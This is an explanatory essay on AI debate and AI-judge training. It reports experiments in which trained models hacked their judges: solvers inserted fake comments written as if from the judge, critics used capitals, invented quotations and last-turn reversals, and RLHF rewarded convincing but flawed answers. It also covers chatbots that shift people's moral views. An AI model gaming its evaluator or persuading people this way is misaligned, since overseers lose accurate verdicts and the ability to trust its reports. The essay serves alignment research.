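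Training on direct human answers can produce the same problem. Kenton and colleagues summarise *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) as showing that RLHF can reward answers that are convincing but factually flawed. One weakness a system could exploit in this way is the preference for agreement in existing comparison data. On a hard question, a flawed answer may be rewarded because the rater doesn't notice the error.

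Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the risk, even when the judge reasons carefully. In one 2026 experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on tasks without checkable answers. When the judge reasoned before scoring, the trained model reached 89.6% on a creative-writing test, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. But another AI model scored that test, and Wang (2026) points out in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* that the trained model owed part of its success to adversarial outputs. A model trained on the verdicts of a larger judge that didn't reason first learned to exploit that judge, but didn't score well with the AI model that scored the test.

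### Training with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a direct comparison of the two kinds of training. They trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the test problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

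The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition in which every problem has a single numerical answer. The researchers used half of the problems for training and half for testing, and compared three methods:

1. In single-player training, the model writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
2. In debate training, a copy of the model acts as a critic and comments on the solution before the judge decides. The same model learns both roles.
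3. In training on verified answers, a computer checks the final answer and there is no judge. This shows roughly how much the model could learn from perfect verdicts.

Without a critic, the model learned to trick the judge. It added comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or an absent opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

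In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The model answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it later in the afternoon, so the right answer is 704. The model also claimed in its solution that the opponent "can't find flaws" and that the judge would find the logic easy to follow, and the judge ruled that 128 was correct.

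### A two-point gain and a steadier judge

The highest accuracy on the test problems was 72.6% with single-player training, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with verified answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45,

or 45% of the gap between learning from this judge alone and learning from the right answers. The percentage is less certain than it looks, because the researchers trained only one model on verified answers. If that model's true peak were a point higher, debate would have recovered 37%. They also put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident, because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

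With single-player training, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed close to its highest point. The researchers could find the single-player peak only because they had the right answers. A developer who relies on a judge usually doesn't have them, and would see the reward rising and keep training past the peak. The two-point gain therefore understates how much debate would help that developer.

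Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC, which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth. If the judge approves *a* right solutions, rejects *b* wrong ones, approves *c* wrong ones and rejects *d* right ones, then

MCC = (a × b − c × d) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are right, and a judge approves 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.61. Suppose the system then learns to fool the judge, which now approves 68 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. The approval rate rises from 72% to 95%, but the MCC falls to 0.15. The verdicts now hardly distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, so further training on them teaches the system little mathematics. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily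 with single-player training and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

Models may also generalize tricks for pleasing the judge more easily than mathematical skills. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. A model could therefore learn a trick from just a few problems where it works.

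### What the critic learned

Some of the critic's objections were useful, such as pointing out a step the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way when instructed to attack every solution, because the reward had overridden the instructions.

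The critic also used tricks to persuade the judge, such as writing in bold and capitals and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and longer, it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but a short limit can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

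In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. They don't mind if the critic lies, because a developer would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. This works as long as the critic persuades the judge less often when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

The critic's arguments were harder to improve than its judgement. It learned to label solutions correctly as right or wrong when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct label. The critic could often tell which solutions were right, so the judge may have slowed its progress by being too inconsistent or too stubborn.

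Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways to make the judge's task easier without a critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions, as raters do in RLHF. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In the other, the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which can help a judge. Its performance peaked lower and then declined faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the model's reasoning.

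In a further test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training soon overcame the instruction, and the solver reached about its usual peak accuracy with or without a critic, although the judge again held up better with one. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because an instruction is easier to override than a habit of deception learned in training.

### Slower training as another explanation

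Training with a critic was also slower, and this alone could have kept the judge reliable for longer, because the model would have taken longer to discover the judge's weaknesses. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues used a *learning rate*, which sets how much a model changes at each step, that was a quarter of the one in single-player training. Only about half of each batch of examples trained the solver. If a model's change were proportional to the learning rate, the debating model would need 400 steps to change as much as the single-player model did in 100.

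Kenton and colleagues don't report a single-player run at the lower learning rate, which would show how much of the difference was due to speed. Their other results suggest that speed isn't the whole explanation. Slower single-player training should reach the same peak and then decline, whereas debate reached a higher peak. When the researchers matched solvers and critics from different points in training, both seemed to have stopped improving after about 40% of the steps, so the model had apparently settled. But a lower learning rate can also change what a model eventually learns, so neither result can replace the missing run.

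Further evidence comes from a deliberately weakened judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Adding a critic kept this judge reliable for longer, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further. Debates with and without the reply both had more than one turn to train, so both presumably used the lower learning rate. If so, a difference in training speed can't explain why the reply helped. With the reply, training on the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training on the ordinary judge with only a critique. The reply made no difference with the ordinary judge.

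Training did not make the arguments more honest. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied in capital letters and accused the critic of bad faith. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw both sides.

### When the judge gets worse but the answers get better

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with another 2026 experiment, in which researchers trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier mathematics problems. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Debate training produced more accurate solutions than single-player training and less accurate ones than training on right answers, as supporters of debate would predict. But in the longer version of debate, the judge became much worse at its task after the first 50 training steps because it rejected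 more and more correct solutions.

The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version, it often began by agreeing that the solution seemed correct, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solutions could still improve because the training compared each solution's reward with the average reward for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose 60% of solutions are right, and the judge approves 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is correct only half the time, but a right solution is still four times as likely to be approved as a wrong one, so training still favours it. If the critic had learned to get right solutions rejected as often as wrong ones, the solver would have learned nothing from the verdicts.

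This experiment is weaker evidence for debate than its accuracy figures suggest. The published results come from a single random starting point, and the researchers had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for single-player training. When Qwen3-30B-A3B itself acted as judge, the methods performed about equally well. Kenton and colleagues also note that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, so the researchers had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Both experiments indicate that a critic can improve the solver's answers and will try to exploit the judge. Their results differ on whether debate keeps the judge reliable, perhaps partly because of the word limit.

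### Does the critic need training?

Training is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated it in 2026 by choosing the best of many attempts. For each problem, an AI model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. A weaker model scored every pair. The researchers then calculated which solution would win if the solver drew *n* solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks *r*th from the bottom out of *N*, the chance that it wins is

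(r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the winner is one of the top ten about 89% of the time. Larger values of *n* simulate more training. The researchers applied the same method to critics, except that the winning critique is the one that gives the solution the lowest score.

The experiments used 28 problems from three collections: programming tasks, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming tasks, choosing the judge's favourite solutions lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this and raised accuracy. On the puzzles, the judge's favourites were already about 20 percentage points more accurate than an average solution. Replies from the solver improved accuracy further on the programming tasks and puzzles, but reduced it on the proofs. Giving the solver more time to think, without a debate, accounted for the gain on the proofs but not for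 the gains on the programming tasks and puzzles.

Choosing the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain, so an ordinary critic that followed its instructions seemed to be enough. This fits poorly with debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it, in which competition between two improving players is supposed to keep both honest. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because their early experiments, in which the critic didn't train, did no better than single-player training and sometimes did worse.

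The two methods search for tricks in different ways, which may explain the disagreement. Thousands of training steps can teach a solver a trick that works on every problem, but choosing among 50 solutions can't. An untrained critic may be good enough until the solver learns to get around it. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that training the critic might start to matter once the solver has learned to exploit the debate. Its estimates for heavily selected critics were also too imprecise to rule out a small benefit.

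### Better debaters without better rebuttals

In an earlier experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model, with eight billion parameters, to argue both sides of debates about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts from earlier debates. The Llama model debated against itself, and they trained it to favour speeches that made the judge more confident in its side. They trained a consultant in the same way.

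The judge was four percentage points more accurate on debates after training than before. The consultant also became more persuasive, and its success rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge did not become more accurate with the consultant. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words in their speeches. The consultant quoted less, and almost all the quotes in its second speech were repeated from its first.

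The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge that neither system had trained against. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned some tricks that worked mainly on one judge.

But the debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. The table shows the judge's average accuracy over all stages of training.

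| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point lead over a single consultant came from the judge hearing a case for both answers. Two consultants arguing for opposite answers were nearly as useful to the judge as a debate, even though they never saw each other's speeches. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues think an opponent may matter more during training, when it discourages tricks that a better argument would expose.

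The experiment measured how well the judge chose between two assigned answers, not whether the model became better at finding the right one. The judge also lacked the text, so the result mainly concerns an information gap. The 2026 experiments are closer to how a developer would use debate, because the solver chose its own answer and the judge saw the same problem.

### The judge's ability and the pace of hacking

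Kenton and colleagues argue that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the system it trains. The hacking could depend on the gap in ability between the two or only on how good the judge is. In October 2026, Wang tried to separate these two explanations by training two small Qwen models on primary-school mathematics problems, with eight judges in 12 combinations and no critic.

The study warrants more caution than most. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the code, ran the experiments, calculated the statistics and wrote the paper. Wang designed the study, checked the figures and takes responsibility for the content. Each combination had only two to four runs. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model being trained, so the study provides little evidence about weak judges overseeing strong systems.

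The basic pattern matches the single-player results from Google DeepMind. With a three-billion-parameter judge, approval of the smaller model's answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a one-billion-parameter judge, approval reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Approval also rose with the strongest judge, but accuracy stayed the same. Even that judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41.

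For each judge, Wang estimated the share of wrong answers accepted late in training among those the judge would have rejected at the start. Judges that were initially better at ranking right answers above wrong ones tended to accept a smaller share (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone did not predict this share well. Three judges of seven or eight billion parameters, from different developers, ended up accepting 37%, 67% and 85% of these wrong answers from the same model.

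The evidence on how quickly judges are fooled is less clear. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model reached the point where half of these wrong answers fooled it 3.5 times sooner than the other judge. That contradicts the idea that a judge's lead protects it, but Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to tell whether the judge's own ability or its lead matters more. It is safer for developers to test a judge against the system during training before anyone relies on it, because neither the judge's size nor its lead reliably predicted how long it would take to be fooled.

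### Is debate in use?

RLHF and RLAIF are established ways of training chatbots, but the laboratories describe debate as research. Anthropic presented it as a research agenda in a progress update from autumn 2023. Google DeepMind's post about the August 2026 experiment describes plans for further work and doesn't claim that the company has trained any released model with debate.

In that post, Kenton and colleagues say they expect developers to use each generation of AI models to judge the next. They think people are too slow to evaluate task attempts that can run to millions of words or more, so people would design the debate rules and audit the results. The debaters would also have to genuinely compete, because two systems already inclined to mislead the judge could cooperate to do so. Under this plan, human error would affect training mainly through the rules, the audits and whatever the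 AI judge had already learned from people.

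## Questions of value, where no correct answer is on record

Almost all the experiments so far scored judges against a known answer. Even the disputed claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* concerned matters of fact. But developers also need to know what people want, and nobody can measure a judge's accuracy on a question such as whether an AI assistant should tell a dying patient a comforting lie.

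### The answer a person would give after reflection

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Askell, describes human values as roughly whatever makes people choose one option over another, corrected by reflection. Irving and Askell define a right answer by reflective equilibrium, the judgement a person would reach without ignorance, haste or bias. They leave open whether some actions are objectively good, because nobody can yet train a system on that kind of goodness.

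Philosophers, following John Rawls, use the term "reflective equilibrium" for a process in which a person compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revises either until they fit. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, but thinks they should lie to a murderer about where a friend is hiding, has to give up one of these views. *Wide* reflective equilibrium also takes in background theories, such as theories of human nature.

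*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares wide reflective equilibrium with the training of AI models. In this analogy, pretraining text supplies unrefined moral intuitions, and people's comparisons in RLHF supply more considered judgements. That seems generous to direct questioning, since a rater who picks an answer in a few seconds hasn't tested the choice against any principle. A debater could point out when the choice conflicts with something else the rater believes.

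### Whether there is a settled preference to find

This standard assumes that a definite answer remains once a person's limitations are gone. Irving and Askell have doubts about this themselves, and cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that people are rational agents inside an "error-prone psychological shell". Sugden's *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* (2015) criticises economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors that hide a person's true preferences. Those economists define true preferences as what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, which is close to Irving and Askell's definition.

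In one of Sugden's examples, people choose a snack to be delivered a week later. The hungrier they are when they choose, the more likely they are to pick a Mars bar over an apple. This looks like a mistake, because their hunger now has no bearing on their hunger next week. Sugden explains that hunger draws attention to energy and taste, where the Mars bar does better, and away from health and refreshment. To find the "true" preference, someone would have to decide how much attention each feature should get. Giving every feature equal attention doesn't settle it, because the effect on a person's weight could count as one feature or as two, health and slimness. Defining the right amount of attention as whatever reveals the true preference would be circular.

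Sugden also doubts that correct reasoning can rank every pair of options. If it can't rank the apple and the Mars bar, a person who chooses differently when hungry hasn't made an error.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a mistaken preference without imagining a hidden rational agent. If someone cares about their health and regrets every sugar binge, their other attitudes show that they would do better to choose fruit. This reasoning works when a person's other attitudes agree, but it doesn't settle the choice for someone who likes both snacks and regrets neither.

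A judge asked directly about the snacks would state different preferences before and after lunch. A debater could mention the effect of hunger, and some people would then change their answer. But debaters also choose which features to mention, so a debate directs the judge's attention just as hunger does. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, likewise describe values as dependent on context and changing over time, and ask what alignment should then aim at.

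### Asking in the light of an argument

Irving and Askell contrast two forms of question: "Do you prefer A or B?" and "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" They suspect that the second gets more accurate answers because it targets the reasoning behind a preference.

Suppose a judge first favors telling a dying patient a comforting lie, then switches to telling the truth after considering that the patient once asked never to be deceived about an illness. The judge may have applied a value they already held to a fact they had overlooked. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people rarely have ready-made preferences for new situations and form them by reflecting. It cites consumer research in which people stated more stable preferences after weighing the trade-offs. Its method helps people work out their values through dialogue with an AI system,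 without an opposing debater.

Research on arguments between people offers some further support. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) found that successful persuasion was associated with similarity in the values people expressed. The arguments may have worked because they appealed to values the listener already held, or because people are easier to persuade when the speaker resembles them.

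The opposite possibility is that S creates the preference it seems to reveal. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Everyone first read advice for or against pushing the stranger. ChatGPT wrote all the advice in 2022, but half of the versions attributed it to a "moral advisor", and half gave the recommendation without the argument.

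| Advice | Right to push, if advised to push | Right to push, if advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

The gap of 57 percentage points in the first row implies that at least 57% of people would have followed the advice whichever way it pointed. The arguments made no significant difference, so people were apparently responding to the recommendation itself. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant and that any advice offers a way out. Nobody in the experiment answered without advice or heard both sides. A debate contains two opposite recommendations, which might cancel out and leave people to weigh the arguments.

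In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a control chatbot that wasn't. The persuasive chatbot moved judgements by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shift was 1.0 to 2.1. The control chatbot had no effect. Participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. The persuasive chatbot could make them either stricter or more lenient, which would be odd if the conversations had only brought out settled values.

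People may not want a change even if it lasts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging an interaction by *reflective endorsement*, meaning whether the person still supports it when they look back later. This would reveal a verdict that the judge regrets the next day, but it would miss manipulation that succeeded completely, because the person would look back with the altered values. Researchers could also hold several debates on the same question, with different debaters and speaking orders. If similar judges reach opposite verdicts in different debates, the verdicts depend more on the debates than on the judges' values.

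### One application under two names

Irving and Askell propose two kinds of experiment that avoid part of the problem. The first builds on a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in reply to real job advertisements. They randomly gave each résumé a white-sounding or an African American-sounding name, and the name significantly changed the chance of a response. An employer who reads a résumé is in effect answering the direct question of whether to call the applicant back. In the new experiment, some judges would read a short debate before answering. An argument that used an applicant's name against them might look so obviously racist that some judges would stop discriminating.

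Nobody knows which applicants deserve a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. We can therefore measure bias as the gap between the callback rates for two types of name. Suppose that judges who answer directly call back 40% of applicants with one type of name and 30% with the other, and that the rates after a debate are 37.5% and 32.5%. Debate has then halved the bias, from 10 percentage points to 5.

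This standard is incomplete because a judge who rejects everybody also has a gap of zero. Researchers would need to check separately that judges still prefer strong résumés to weak ones. The test would still catch some hidden discrimination. For example, if a debater attacked an applicant's hobby only when the name sounded African American, the gap would remain, because the same hobby appears under both names.

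Unlike the employers in the original study, the judges would know they were in an experiment and might hide their bias. With the rates in the example, the experiment would also need about 2,800 independent judgements in each of the four groups, or more than 11,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that debate had halved the gap.

### Choices between gambles

The other proposal is to hold debates about gambles, because researchers know many of the biases that affect such choices. Irving and Askell give the example of choosing between $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with a 40% chance and $3 otherwise. The gamble pays an average of

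0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $3 = $2.20.

Someone who takes the certain $2 may simply dislike risk, so the average doesn't show that they are wrong. Researchers can test whether a person's choices are consistent with one another. Irving and Askell mention a family of gambles with 11 adjustable features that can reproduce 14 known biases and supply any number of new questions. They also warn that if a short calculation proves which gamble is better, a dishonest debater has no chance, and researchers learn little about harder debates.

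The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test of consistency. In its usual form, people make two choices:

1. Option A pays $1 million for certain. Option B has a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
2. Option C has an 11% chance of $1 million. Option D has a 10% chance of $5 million. Both otherwise pay nothing.

Many people choose A and D. Suppose 100 numbered tickets decide the payments. On 89 of them, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other 11, A and C pay $1 million, while B and D pay $5 million on ten and nothing on one. According to the *sure-thing principle*, tickets that pay the same either way shouldn't affect the choice, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. The principle rules out choosing A with D or B with C. It allows either A with C or B with D, so two people can satisfy it while making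 opposite choices.

The statistician Leonard Savage had made this principle part of his theory of rational choice, but he broke it himself when he first faced the problem. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he then convinced himself he had made an error. Supporters of debate hope its arguments will likewise reveal inconsistencies that the judge then wants to correct.

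Other people hear the arguments and keep their inconsistent choices. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, gave 147 people problems of this type, with incentives to choose what they really preferred. Hearing arguments about the principle did not move their choices towards it overall. Afterwards, the choices showed the pattern that Allais had defended, which they had not shown before. If people value certainty for its own sake, the arguments may still have helped them see what they wanted. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), by contrast, found that many people wanted to follow principles of this kind and revised choices that broke them. Researchers running a debate experiment with gambles would therefore need to ask judges whether they regard an inconsistency as a mistake.

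### AI systems debating moral questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion for *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They kept the 145 of 300 questions on which none of the four debating models changed its answer when the question was reworded. They treated each model's stable answer as its belief, which they admit is a fairly weak measure. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model from Anthropic.

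Before each debate in which the two sides took turns, a model read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with its belief, then chose a side. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, read about a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely switched when they were given no description. If both debaters could choose freely, as in the original proposal, both might choose the opinion the judge already holds, in which case the judge would never hear the argument against it. The 2025 experiment avoided this by assigning the other debater the opposite position.

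Models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the judge was also an AI model and may have shared many of the debaters' beliefs. If so, a model defending its own belief was often telling the judge something it already believed. The judge did tend to pick the same position on a question whoever argued for it, with agreement of about 85% across debates and 78% across consultancies. The researchers didn't ask the judge for its opinion without any arguments, so these figures don't show how often debate changed its mind.

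Two other results suggest that the verdicts are a poor guide to values. When debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated the ones models wrote against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant, even though these arguments won less often.

The rules also matter when models try to agree, according to *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). When debates about everyday dilemmas ended in agreement, the values the models cited had become more alike. Models that changed their verdict sometimes adopted values that only their opponent had mentioned at first.

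No published experiment appears to have compared debate with direct questioning as a source of training data on people's values. Some studies include parts of such a comparison. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) included a control group that judged moral dilemmas without an AI system, then tested whether any effect carried over to all participants' views on 11 policy proposals. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people judged a dilemma, read AI-written arguments against their answer, and judged it again. A full comparison would also need a group that read both sides and a group that spent the same time thinking alone. Researchers could then train a system on each group's answers and ask people weeks later which system best reflects what they want.

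### When people still disagree

Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to disagree about some actions even at reflective equilibrium. Voudouris and colleagues list plural and contested values as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, separate from biased judgement. Better judges would reduce bias, but people who reason well can still disagree about values.

Direct questioning, as developers usually practise it, hides this kind of disagreement. Suppose 60% of people would always tell the dying patient the truth and 40% would always tell the comforting lie. The Bradley–Terry formula scores the truth 0.41 points above the lie, the same gap as if every person were undecided and chose the truth 60% of the time. Strong training with these scores as the reward would then produce a system that nearly always tells the truth and barely reflects the views of the 40%.

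Compromise answers can hide disagreement too. If half the people rate an action 2 out of 10 and the other half rate it 8, the average is 5, which nobody chose. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a single moderate answer can conceal groups with incompatible values, and that a system may reflect the majority's values while imposing serious burdens on minorities. Developers can avoid some of these problems by recording who gave each answer and learning separate rewards for different people or groups. They would still have to decide what a shared system should do when those rewards conflict.

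Debate can help separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Two people may disagree about lowering a speed limit because one doubts that it would prevent any deaths. A debater may resolve that doubt with convincing crash statistics. But the two may still disagree about how much extra travel time is worth accepting to save a life, which statistics can't settle.

But a debate still ends with a winner, and on a question of value the winner may depend on the judge. Debaters would learn to argue for whatever most judges prefer, unless they know the judge, in which case they could say what that judge wants to hear, as the models in the 2025 experiment tended to do. A debater might also answer that reasonable people disagree, but would learn to do so only if judges rewarded that answer, and a judge with strong views might not.

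Irving and Askell suggest that a system should recognise such disagreements, and could then choose an action that is reasonable on every view or leave the matter to further human discussion. They think inaction is usually a safe fallback, though not for a driver whose brakes have failed and who has to swerve left or right. The case of the dying patient is similar, because an assistant may reveal the truth by declining to answer.
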